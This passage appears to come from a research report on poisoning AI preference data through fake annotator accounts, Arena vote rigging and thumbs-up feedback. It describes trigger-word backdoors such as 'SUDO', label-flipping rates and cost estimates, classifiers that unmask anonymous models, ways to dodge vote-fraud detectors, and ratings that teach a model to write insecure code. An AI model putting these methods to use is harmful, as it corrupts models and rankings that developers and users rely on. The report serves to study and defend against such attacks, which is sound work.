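Stoudt pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, a month after two other executives did, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* reports a fourth guilty plea, from Frank Nappo, a senior leader at both companies, and says investigators count at least 64 victims, including Google. It describes the product as survey data and mentions no connection to AI training.

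In this case, false data certainly reached customers, including hospitals and universities. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) reports that David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, abandoned manuscripts that relied on a survey he had bought from Op4G in 2020. An FBI agent told him that there was no way to know how much of his data was false. He collected all the data again, and his main findings held up with slightly different numbers. Researchers who had published a 2023 study on young adults with cancer also could not establish whether their data was false, and they asked the journal to retract the study.

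The case is relevant to preference data because developers who buy labels usually rely on the supplier to know how many people produced them. In Douceur's terms, the supplier is the authority that vouches for each identity. Op4G held that role while also running the fraud, so stricter identity checks by the company would not have protected anyone. Customers who tested for speed and repeated addresses were looking for mistakes that Op4G had already taught the ants to avoid. An executive who joined Op4G in 2022 discovered the fraud about six months later and exposed it as a whistleblower.

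It is unknown whether any supplier of preference data has done the same. A supplier could use the same method, and would find it easier in one respect. A survey customer could compare the answers with known facts about patients, but a developer usually has no correct answers to check preferences against.

### No confirmed case of steering

The cases above provide different kinds of evidence:

| Case | Accounts change hands | One operator holds several | False work submitted | False work reached a customer |
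|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier accounts tested by AlgorithmWatch | Likely, from images of two accounts | One unconfirmed claim of 40 | Not examined | Not examined |
| Facebook groups counted by Business Insider | Widely offered, number of real sales unknown | Scale's documents mention duplicate accounts | Not examined | Not examined |
| Scale's project for Google | Not examined | Some removed contributors returned | Yes, according to internal documents | Disputed |
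| Op4G and Slice surveys | Not needed, since the supplier issued the links | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These investigations and court papers contain no confirmed case of anyone using linked accounts to steer a language model's preferences. The only case documented all the way from operator to customer involved surveys, and the motive was money. On the labelling platforms, people wanted better pay or access to work, and reporters found no one who cared which answers a model would learn to prefer.

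This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. The AlgorithmWatch reporters examined how people obtained accounts, not how they did the tasks. Scale's staff were looking for gibberish and chatbot text, and would not have counted a label that favours one company's product as spam. An operator who wanted to steer a model would also try to submit work that passed review.

People pay crowds of strangers to influence rankings elsewhere. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (Héder, 2018) followed a crowdsourcing site called Microworkers for a year and recorded 7,426 campaigns with about 1.86 million small tasks. Almost 90% of the tasks served online promotion, including the manipulation of votes and search engines. If each task went to a different person with one account, buying votes this way would resemble bribery more than a Sybil attack. But some customers also paid workers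 to create accounts in bulk.

An operator on a labelling platform might also be able to learn what the customer wants. Scale kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven confidential manuals for Google described weaknesses in its chatbot, Bard, and how contractors should address them. An operator who had read such a manual could follow it on most tasks and give dishonest labels on only a few.

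The cost of the accounts might not be much of an obstacle either. Suppose an operator rents twenty accounts for half of their earnings, the platform pays $35 an hour, and each comparison takes five minutes. Labelling 2,000 comparisons, or 5% of the example dataset, would take about 167 hours and earn about $5,800, of which the operator would keep about $2,900. Unless the platform caught the accounts before paying them, the developer's payments for labelling would cover the cost of the attack.

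## What a given share of poisoned comparisons does to a model: the experiments

If an operator supplied 2,000 of a dataset's 40,000 comparisons, the effect on the finished model would depend on what those comparisons contained and how the developer trained on them. Several research groups have tested this by altering part of a preference dataset, training a model on it and measuring what changed. In one experiment, altering 0.3% of the labels brought complete success, while in another 4% was too little. These two results are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different aims and the first result is for a reward model, while the second is for a language model after the whole training process.

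### A backdoor in Llama 2

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr ran one of the earliest experiments. They took the roughly 42,500 comparisons about harmlessness from Bai and colleagues' data, added the word "SUDO" to some of the prompts, and swapped the labels on those comparisons so that the more harmful answer was preferred. They then trained reward models and chat models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta.

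They tested each reward model on about 2,200 fresh comparisons, with and without the trigger, and counted how often it gave the safer answer the higher score. Without any poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter reward model did so for 73.3% of the prompts that contained "SUDO". When they poisoned 0.5% of the training data, just 212 comparisons, the figure fell to 42.5%, so the model now favoured the harmful answer more often than not. It fell further to 38.2% at a poisoning rate of 3% and 28.2% at 5%, then barely moved when they doubled the rate to 10%. The larger reward model behaved much the same way, dropping from 76.3% to 45.1% at the lowest rate. (The averages for the two sizes are the 75% and 44% in the paper's introduction.)

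On prompts without the trigger, the smaller reward model's accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% throughout. A developer who measured accuracy only on ordinary test data would have seen nothing wrong.

The language models were much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr gave them 224 test prompts, with and without "SUDO", and used an unpoisoned reward model to score how harmful the answers were. At poisoning rates up to 4%, adding the trigger made little difference. At 5% the backdoor appeared in both sizes of model, and at 10% it was stronger. In response to a prompt about whether to run over a person blocking the car, the larger model gave no real answer at 4% and agreed at 5%.

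Two changes lowered the threshold to 3%. The first was to poison only the most harmful conversations about murder, which produced a backdoor that worked on that topic but seldom on others. The second was to run the reinforcement learning twice over the same prompts. This backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the model trained on poisoned prompts more often (about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130). Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of times the model trains on it.

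They also report that answers to ordinary prompts stayed as harmless as before, which would help the backdoor escape notice. But in some of their published sample conversations, models poisoned at 10% answered harmful prompts with only three dots. A reward model measuring harmlessness may count such an answer as harmless, though a developer reading it would see that something had gone wrong. Even the unpoisoned models were unpolished and often answered "Sorry, what?"

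### Why a poisoned reward model may leave the language model unharmed

If the language model rarely gives a harmful answer during reinforcement learning, the poisoned reward model has few chances to reward one. Rando and Tramèr's attacker can plant prompts that reappear at this stage but cannot write or label the answers.

Raising the poisoning rate helps the attacker because more of the prompts contain the trigger and the reward model favours harmful answers by a wider margin. At 0.5%, the reward model is wrong slightly more often than right, so it provides a weak and inconsistent training signal.

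The attack also depends on the developer reusing the reward model's prompts for reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues did. "SUDO" would be unlikely to appear in fresh prompts, so the language model would have little chance to learn what it does.

Baumgärtner and colleagues met a similar obstacle when they tried to plant praise or criticism of a company or group. They used an 11-billion-parameter language model from Google's FLAN-T5 family. In each of three rounds, the language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and they trained the language model on the selected answers.

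The researchers poisoned both the reward model's data and the example answers that the language model learned to imitate beforehand. Every attack succeeded if the language model mentioned the target in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. They infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model's data would probably need a target that the clean language model already mentions about that often.

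This matters for linked accounts because annotators on an ordinary labelling page can't supply answers, so the operator of those accounts would have to wait for the model to mention a rare brand unprompted.

### Praise, long answers and one promoted reply

Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 comparisons to Stanford's Reddit data, a poisoning rate of 1%, and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, a rate of 4.6%. The 1% understates the poisoning of the Reddit data, because they also put 2,000 of their answers into the much smaller set of examples the language model was trained to copy, where those answers made up 5.1%.

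Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two tones (praise and criticism) and two datasets. They called an attack successful if the intended mentions became more frequent over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers by the third. By this standard, 18 succeeded. Praise was far easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve praise attacks, at least 95% of the final model's answers mentioned the target favourably, whereas in five of the criticism attacks, 3% or less mentioned it unfavourably.

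An assistant that praises Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would soon attract complaints. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest that an attacker might want mentions only in reply to certain prompts, but they did not test that version. Ordinary tests of the reward models, however, showed little sign of the poisoning. The models' accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72% on Anthropic's data and 73% on Reddit's.

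In the *RLHFPoison* experiments, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and left the answers unchanged. They aimed to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write longer answers, which cost users money because companies often charge for language models by the length of the text.

Flipping labels at random among comparisons where annotators had rejected the longer answer made the poisoned model give a longer answer than an unpoisoned one to 57.1% of test prompts, and raised the average length from 63 to 74 tokens (words or parts of words). Selecting flips to favour length strongly, while disturbing the model's safety training as little as possible, raised these figures to 73.1% and 86 tokens.

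Selecting which comparisons to flip also made the attack harder to notice, because the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to only 9.9% with selected flips and to 13.7% with random ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, selected flips lengthened answers no more than random ones did.

An operator with twenty annotator accounts can't search a company's whole dataset, so the random version is probably closer to what linked accounts could achieve. Wang and colleagues say future work should consider attackers who can see only a small part of the data.

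They also flipped 5% of labels to favour exclamation marks, which raised the share of answers containing them from 1.7% to 76.3%. Another attack tried to plant a backdoor that would lengthen answers only to questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers to 70.2% of those questions, but also to 54.4% of the others.

Wu and colleagues had the narrowest aim, to promote or demote a single existing answer, and they needed the fewest labels. They used 30,000 comparisons about harmlessness and a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. To make promotion difficult, they picked the answer that a clean reward model had ranked lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90 comparisons, succeeded every time, and the same share was enough to demote the highest-ranked answer.

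The attack also remained effective after reinforcement learning. The clean model chose a randomly picked target answer less than 1% of the time. After Wu and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels, the trained model chose it 93% of the time, and that rose to 99% when they flipped 5%.

These figures come from a single run, because training was expensive, and from a dataset unusually favourable to the attack. Many of its comparisons contain identical or very similar answers, so flipping labels on different comparisons promotes the same reply. The attack was weaker on other kinds of data. In Wu and colleagues' tests on comparisons of simulated robot movements, its success rate was only slightly above 50% on two of the three tasks, even with 10% of the labels flipped. Promoting one reply is also a smaller change than making a model obey every harmful request that contains a password.

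### One attack, 21 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attack on 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, because a single model may be unusually easy or hard to poison. They trained the models with DPO and left the earlier fine-tuning data clean.

The researchers simulated an attacker who wanted a model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt ended with an ordinary question, "What do you think?" They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons, using GPT-4o-mini to work the target into the preferred answers. Each poisoned model's score is the increase, in percentage points, in how often it mentioned the target compared with a model trained on clean data.

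Averaged over the four targets, the score was 0.7 for Yi-1.5-9b, 18.4 for Llama-3.1-8b, 42.5 for Llama-3-8b and 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. The target mattered as much as the model, with Llama-2-7b scoring 95.9 for Trump and 4.3 for Tesla.

Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama-2-13b averaged 12.0, far below the smaller Llama-2 model's 66.9, but Qwen-2.5's Tesla score rose from 3.8 at 7 billion parameters to 77.4 at 14 billion. A developer therefore can't apply a threshold from one experiment to a different model, or even to a different target in the same model.

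Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models mentioned the targets about as often as clean models did. Llama-2-13b was an exception; its rate of Starbucks mentions differed from the clean model's by 16 points.

Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the size of the effect. Such a curve has no safe rate below which poisoning suddenly stops working. Rando and Tramèr may have found a jump between 4% and 5% because reinforcement learning makes poisoning harder, or because they tested only a few rates.

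### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

A good reason to expect this is that, with DPO, the language model learns from the attacker's chosen text without first having to produce anything like it. DPO therefore avoids the stage at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor faded at low poisoning rates.

The closest comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning in these experiments uses Llama 2, Anthropic's data and a poisoning rate of 3%. With DPO, Fu and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter model mention Trump almost every time the trigger appeared. With reinforcement learning, Rando and Tramèr's general backdoor failed at that rate. But the attacks had different goals, and getting a model to name a politician is surely easier than undoing its safety training. The DPO attack also had little effect on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and Wu and colleagues succeeded with reinforcement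 learning at 1%.

Random label flips also hurt DPO more than a reward model in one of the noise experiments described earlier, which fits the same suspicion. To settle this, researchers would have to train the same model on the same poisoned comparisons with both methods, for several attack goals.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a mathematical analysis of label flips in DPO, suggests where a difference could arise. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training. The paper assumes a simplified model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights.

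In this setting, the effect of a flip on the training gradient doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the two possible labels pull the scores in opposite directions with strengths of 0.27 and 0.73, so flipping the label changes the pull by 1. If the model gave A a higher probability, the strengths might be 0.1 and 0.9, but they would still add up to 1.

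Each flip therefore adds a fixed vector to the gradient. For a comparison i, in Yang and colleagues' notation, it is:

change in gradient = oᵢ × β × Δψᵢ

Here oᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the original label, Δψᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features, and β is a DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. An attacker who wants a particular final model must find a set of flips whose vectors add up to the right total. This is hard in general, like picking items from a list so that their prices come to an exact sum.

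The analysis also gives a minimum number of flips. If G is the length of the gradient that the attacker has to cancel, and no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, then:

flips needed ≥ G / 2β

With β = 0.1 and G = 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The training penalty is summed over all comparisons, so doubling the amount of honest data with more of the same kind roughly doubles both G and the minimum number of flips. This supports Rando and Tramèr's view that the share of poisoned data matters more than the count. Yang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number of new comparisons an attacker must add also grows in proportion to the dataset.

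The same fixed-vector property holds for a reward model whose scores are a weighted sum of features. Under these simplifications, a flip affects DPO much as it affects the first stage of RLHF, so any extra protection in RLHF would have to come from the reinforcement learning that follows. In a real neural network, the features change during training, and the effect of a flip generally changes with them.

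Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on small samples of the Stanford data. In one test they flipped 7 of 50 labels, computed the resulting model, and checked whether the methods could identify those seven. Both methods found all seven, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. This shows that the search can succeed when a solution exists and the attacker has all the data. The 14% poisoning rate in a sample of 50 is weak evidence of how many flips would steer a full language model.

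### The results in one table

Poisoning rates are shares of the preference data in each experiment.

| Study | Model and training | What the attacker changed | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B, reward model | Trigger in the prompt, labels | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B, full RLHF | The same | 5% | General backdoor in the final model |
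| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B, full RLHF | The same, murder only | 3% | Backdoor that seldom worked on other topics |
| Wang and colleagues, *RLHFPoison* | LLaMA-7B, full RLHF | Selected labels | 5% | Longer answers to 73.1% of prompts, or 57.1% with random selection |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, training on the best of 32 answers | Whole added comparisons, plus example answers | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
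| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, reward model | Selected labels | 0.3% | One answer promoted or demoted every time |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, full RLHF | Selected labels | 1% | Model chose the target answer 93% of the time, up from under 1% |
| Fu and colleagues | 21 models up to 14B, DPO | Trigger in the prompt, preferred answers | 3% | Average rise in mentions from 0.7 points to over 80, depending on the model |
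| Yang and colleagues | Simplified model, DPO | 7 selected labels out of 50 | 14% | Search methods found all the planned flips |

### From poisoning rates to accounts

Rando and Tramèr write that a poisoning rate of 5% "might be impractical in real scenarios". In later experiments, attackers with narrower aims succeeded at 3%, 1% or less, which suggests that attacks may be more practical than the 5% figure implies. Whether they are depends on how hard it is to supply that share of the data, which is easier to judge from the number of accounts needed than from a percentage.

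In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, 5% is about 2,130 comparisons. The operator with 57 Mechanical Turk accounts in Wang, Jui and Thorpe's password study would need to submit 38 from each account to reach that share. At five minutes per comparison, this would take about 177 hours, or a little over three hours per account. One person working full-time could finish in less than five weeks, and a small team in a few days.

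Poisoning 5% of a dataset of that size on an open platform therefore looks quite practical, provided the accounts qualify for the project and nobody removes their labels. In a dataset of a million comparisons, the same rate would mean 50,000 labels, or 878 from each of the 57 accounts. At five minutes per label, that is about two years of full-time work for one person. It would be fair to call that "impractical" for an operator working alone, though perhaps not for a company with a budget.

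The next table converts other results in the same way, rounding up where necessary. It leaves out the Reddit data, which comes from public votes.

| Result | Altered comparisons | From each of 57 accounts | Accounts needed at 100 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the reward model only, 0.5% | 212 | 4 | 3 |
| Murder backdoor in the final model, 3% | About 1,280 | 23 | 13 |
| General backdoor in the final model, 5% | About 2,130 | 38 | 22 |
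| Praise or criticism in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 4.6% | 2,000 | 36 | 20 |
| Longer answers, 5% | About 16,500 | 290 | 165 |
| One answer promoted in the reward model, 0.3% | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| One answer promoted in the final model, 1% | 300 | 6 | 3 |

The smallest numbers are the most misleading because they depend on poisoning particular comparisons. To promote one answer in the reward model, Wu and colleagues needed 90 particular comparisons out of 30,000. An account with 100 randomly assigned tasks would receive 0.3 of them on average. Even 57 such accounts, labelling 5,700 comparisons between them, would receive only about 17. A single account could carry out the attack only if its owner could find and choose the right tasks.

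Label-flipping experiments also understate how many labels an attacker must submit. Researchers count only the labels they changed, and they can pick comparisons where the original annotator disagreed with the attacker. An operator of Sybil accounts also receives comparisons where an honest annotator would have given the answer the operator wants. If that happens half the time, the operator must submit about 2,000 labels to flip 1,000.

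If annotators write their own prompts, a backdoor can avoid this problem, because the operator decides what every comparison is about. That makes Rando and Tramèr's attack one of the easier ones to carry out through accounts, although its poisoning rate is among the highest in the table. A developer who searches the data for odd words might spot "SUDO" in 2,000 prompts. The everyday question that Fu and colleagues used as a trigger would be much harder to notice.

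### Edited datasets and live projects

These researchers edited datasets that other people had already collected. None of them opened linked accounts on a labelling platform and submitted poisoned labels to a working project, so the experiments don't test whether a real operator could pass the entry test, obtain enough tasks and keep the accounts from being banned.

Most of the experiments also assume that nobody checks the labels. Rando and Tramèr state this assumption and argue that it fits how Bai and colleagues collected their data. They expect checking to become harder if developers start to automatically use feedback from millions of chatbot users.

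The few tests of countermeasures gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues deleted the 5% of training examples that disagreed most with the model. This reduced the share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter therefore removed only part of the attack and damaged the model's safety training. Wu and colleagues tried several defences designed for other kinds of poisoning, and their attack on the LLaMA reward model still succeeded almost every time. All of these defences used only the finished dataset, without the account names, payment details or login records that are most likely to reveal a Sybil attack.

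The attack could also work differently in a live project. The answers in Anthropic's dataset came from Anthropic's models, not from the Llama models that Rando and Tramèr trained. In a live project, an operator could test prompts on the developer's current model and keep those that produce harmful answers, which might make each poisoned comparison more effective. But if the model refuses every harmful request, both answers are safe and the operator has no harmful answer to prefer.

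The effect of model size is also an open question. Rando and Tramèr tested two sizes and Fu and colleagues tested 21 models, and neither group found that larger models resist poisoning better. But the largest model in these experiments had about 14 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the original GPT-3, so the range is too narrow to predict how a much larger model would respond to the same 5%.

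## Public votes and feedback buttons, where accounts cost least

Anyone can vote on a public leaderboard or rate a chatbot's answers without passing an entry test, and a second account often requires only another email address. But someone running linked accounts earns nothing for the work, and usually has to outweigh far more honest users than on a labelling platform.

### How Arena ranks models

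Arena, which has also been called LMArena, is the best-known voting site. Visitors write their own prompts, and the site picks two anonymous models at random. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once to give each model a single score, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a new model joins the leaderboard once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

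A high place can bring a company publicity, funding and revenue, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

### Recognising an anonymous model

To promote one model, an operator has to identify which answers that model wrote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers told most target models from the rest with over 95% accuracy. Asking a model for its name often worked too, but Arena already discarded votes when an answer contained a model's name.

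The company that makes a model can recognize its answers even more easily, by logging every answer its service gives and checking whether either of the two on the screen is in the log.

Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed present. The attacker needed 3,127 votes to raise the fifth-placed model to first, and 381 to raise the lowest-ranked model they tested by four places. Among the top five, moving a model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on how close its neighbours were and how many votes they already had.

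The attacker needed about 206,000 prompts to cast 3,127 useful votes, because a random pair seldom includes the target model. A limit on prompts would therefore hinder this attacker much more than the same limit on votes.

### Why votes on other models matter

An operator can avoid most of this waste by voting on every pair. Suppose model X has won 60 of 100 contests with model Z, model Y has won 62 of 100 with Z, and X and Y have never been compared. Y ranks above X. If the operator casts four votes for Z over Y, Y's win rate drops to 59.6% (62 of 104) and Y falls below X, although none of the four votes involved X.

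Chains of head-to-head contests link every model on a leaderboard to every other, so a vote on any pair can slightly shift the whole ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits these links. The attacker tries to identify both models in each pair, then casts the vote that most helps the target model.

The experiments used about 1.7 million historical votes across 129 models. In an idealised test where the attacker always knew which two models were being compared, 20,000 new votes raised the target by about 10 places on average. The same number raised it by about four places when the attacker manipulated only the pairs that included the target. Even when the target never appeared in a new pair, it gained five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the target's gain by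 at most one place.

Min and colleagues say that "hundreds" of new votes can improve a model's ranking. Their main experiments used 20,000, so hundreds are probably enough only for a small improvement.

A more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes, and a classifier guessed the models' identities. The target model rose about five places on average when the attacker had the full voting history, and about three when it had only the published scores. The classifier also recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers that the researchers fetched from three models through Arena itself.

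*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found that making 10% of the votes adversarial moved all three of its test models by more than four places. Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 votes to a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, which lifted some models by as many as 20 places. Fewer than 2,000 added votes were often enough to lift a model two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

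### Rigging a ranking with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues also showed that an operator can distort a ranking without casting dishonest votes. If a model is unusually good in one language, the operator can write every prompt in that language and vote for whichever answer is better. In their simulation, extra votes on Hungarian prompts moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. As few as 500 added prompts could change a model's rank.

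Checking these votes for errors would find nothing, because an honest Hungarian speaker might have voted the same way. Only the mix of prompts is unusual. A site could correct for an excess of Hungarian prompts, but an excess of creative prompts is harder to notice, and sorting prompts by whether they involved creativity, complexity, specialist knowledge or mathematics produced gains of up to 14 places.

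An attacker can duplicate the models on a leaderboard as well as the voters. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model raised another model by up to 15 places, and combining extra copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places. A developer would need to get the copies listed, so this attack depends on the site's rules for admitting models rather than its control of voters' accounts.

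All of these attacks are simulations. Fleisig and colleagues did not try theirs on the live site, for ethical reasons. They found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so a change in ranking that took 2,000 votes in their data might take about 100,000 there. Its specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have closer to 100,000 votes in total, so they are easier targets.

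### Defences and Arena's response

Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- The site suspends anyone who makes the same choice many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the target was missing, but an attacker can avoid it by varying the choices.
- The site looks for voters whose choices differ from those of normal users. When the attacker made about 20% of its votes look normal, detection fell to 20%, while the target kept more than 85% of its gain.
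- The site discards votes that contradict the models' past record. Even when it discarded every vote against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time, the target still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten.

The last defence also discards honest votes. If one model wins 75% of its contests against another, a quarter of the voters sincerely preferred the one that usually loses.

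Huang and colleagues tested a way to detect attackers who vote in line with the public ranking to look like ordinary users. The site publishes slightly altered scores and treats as suspicious anyone whose votes match the altered scores better than the true ones. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

Fleisig and colleagues adapted a defence from election rules. The Bradley-Terry method behaves like the Borda count, in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Researchers have documented strategic voting in Kiribati, which has used this count. Nauru uses a variant that gives much less weight to low placings, and manipulation seems to work less well there. A similar weighting of Arena votes reduced the largest gain from copied models from 15 places to eight, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places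 to 2.81.

None of these methods needs to know who is behind an account. Huang and colleagues also worked out how the number of accounts affects the price of an attack:

cost = (actions ÷ actions allowed per account) × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

The number of accounts is rounded up, and an action is a prompt or a vote. The classifier's estimated cost is $440. With no limit per account, the operator needs only one account and pays little beyond the classifier. If the site allows 100 prompts per account and each account costs $1, the 206,000 prompts in the earlier example require 2,060 accounts, and the attack costs about $2,500. If a login requirement raises the price of an account to $10, the total is about $21,000, which an AI company could easily afford.

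Attacks might cost more if platforms rejected repeated prompts. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a new classifier for each prompt would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or $453,000 for 206,000 prompts. But an attacker may not need to train a new one for each prompt, because Min and colleagues' classifier distinguished among 25 models with about 79% accuracy on prompts it had not seen.

Huang and colleagues warned Arena's developers in August 2024 and then worked with them. Min and colleagues reported their own findings a month later. By January 2025 the site had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots. In a note published with the paper, the developers said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. That statement is now almost two years old, and they might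 not have noticed an operator who imitated normal voters.

Arena also faced criticism in 2025 for letting companies test several private versions of a model. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* addressed this criticism, but the dispute was about how Arena treated AI developers, not about fake voters.

Arena's current *Terms of Use Agreement* forbids the attacks described here. Users may not hold more than one account, vote in bad faith or excessively, take payment for votes, or use the site through automated software. Yet Arena tells users in its FAQ that they may submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Some features are available without registering. If voting is one of them, a limit per account would not stop someone who doesn't log in.

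### From a distorted ranking to a distorted model

A rigged leaderboard misleads its readers, but the votes change how a model behaves only if a developer trains on them or uses them to choose between versions.

Arena makes training possible by publishing part of its data, including prompts, model pairings and vote results. Fleisig and colleagues took prompts and answers from a set of about 100,000 votes, so that set contains what a developer needs to train a reward model. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit.

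When Arena tests an unreleased model, it also privately gives conversation data to the company that made the model, "to help them improve their models". Users agree in the terms that both Arena and the AI providers may use their content to develop and improve products.

These documents establish permission and access, but they don't show that anyone has trained a released model on the votes. Arena's evaluation policy and FAQ don't name any such model, and a company that receives conversations might train on the text without using the votes.

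If a developer did train on these votes, hiding the models' names would offer little protection. An operator needs the names to push a model up the ranking, but can promote a political opinion or a product by reading the two answers and voting for the one that favours it. The operator also writes the prompts, so can easily concentrate the votes on one subject.

Dilution would protect common subjects better than rare ones. If one operator cast 5,000 of Arena's 5 million text votes, a random release of 100,000 votes would contain about 100 of the operator's, or 0.1%. But if all 5,000 were about a little-known company that no other visitor had asked about, all the released comparisons about that company would come from the operator.

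Votes can also influence a model that never trains on them. AI companies test several versions of a model on Arena under code names, and Arena tells users that their votes can influence which versions "move forward". A private test may end after about 1,000 votes, so 100 votes from linked accounts could make up a tenth of the total. Employees could recognise their company's model and favour the version they had worked on, though an outsider would find it harder to tell the versions apart.

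### Changing a model with thumbs up and thumbs down

Ratings from feedback buttons can reach training more directly than public votes, because the company that collects them also trains the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one ordinary user could do with these buttons. Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but can't write the answers or alter the dataset in any other way.

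Despite this restriction, an attacker can teach a model to say something it otherwise wouldn't. The attacker uses prompts that lead the model to produce a chosen false statement about half the time, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down. In tests of such prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the false version 47% of the time, and Zephyr, a model of the same size, did so 68% of the time.

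The main experiments trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The training method, KTO, resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The trained model then answered new questions without the attacker's special instructions.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacker's share | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
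|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, the "wag" | 200 of 2,000 | False answer chosen 51–65% of the time, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, from a baseline of 34% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 100 of about 10,000 | 73%, from the same baseline | Not reported for this mixture |
| Code that skips a security check | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% of solutions |

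The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so ordinary testing could miss this attack too.

The multiple-choice results overstate how well the attack would work in normal use, where people ask open questions. On open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the wag and the financial news in tests with up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. When the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, false statements appeared in only 16% of open answers. The insecure code is more worrying, because it appeared in most open answers after just 200 ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to write such code and only had to start preferring it, whereas it had to learn something new about the wag.

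They also tried DPO and call the results comparable, but the figures are much lower, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The experiments cover small open models without commercial safeguards and assume that the developer trains on the attacker's ratings without removing any.

### What more accounts would add

Hillel and colleagues simulated a single user, so they did not test a Sybil attack. One person could submit 200 ratings in a day or two. Extra accounts would help an attacker if the company limited the number of ratings per user, or trusted a rating only when several users agreed. With a limit of 10 per user, 200 ratings would take 20 accounts. Those accounts could also repeat the same claim in different words, so that it looked like the opinion of 20 people.

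It is unsettled whether the number of poisoned ratings or their share of all ratings matters more, so it is unclear how many accounts an operator would need in a large product. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number matters more, because honest ratings on other subjects do little to cancel the poisoned ones. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more for their backdoor. Both results may be right, since Rando and Tramèr's honest comparisons taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed the attack, while no honest user in the other study was rating answers about wags.

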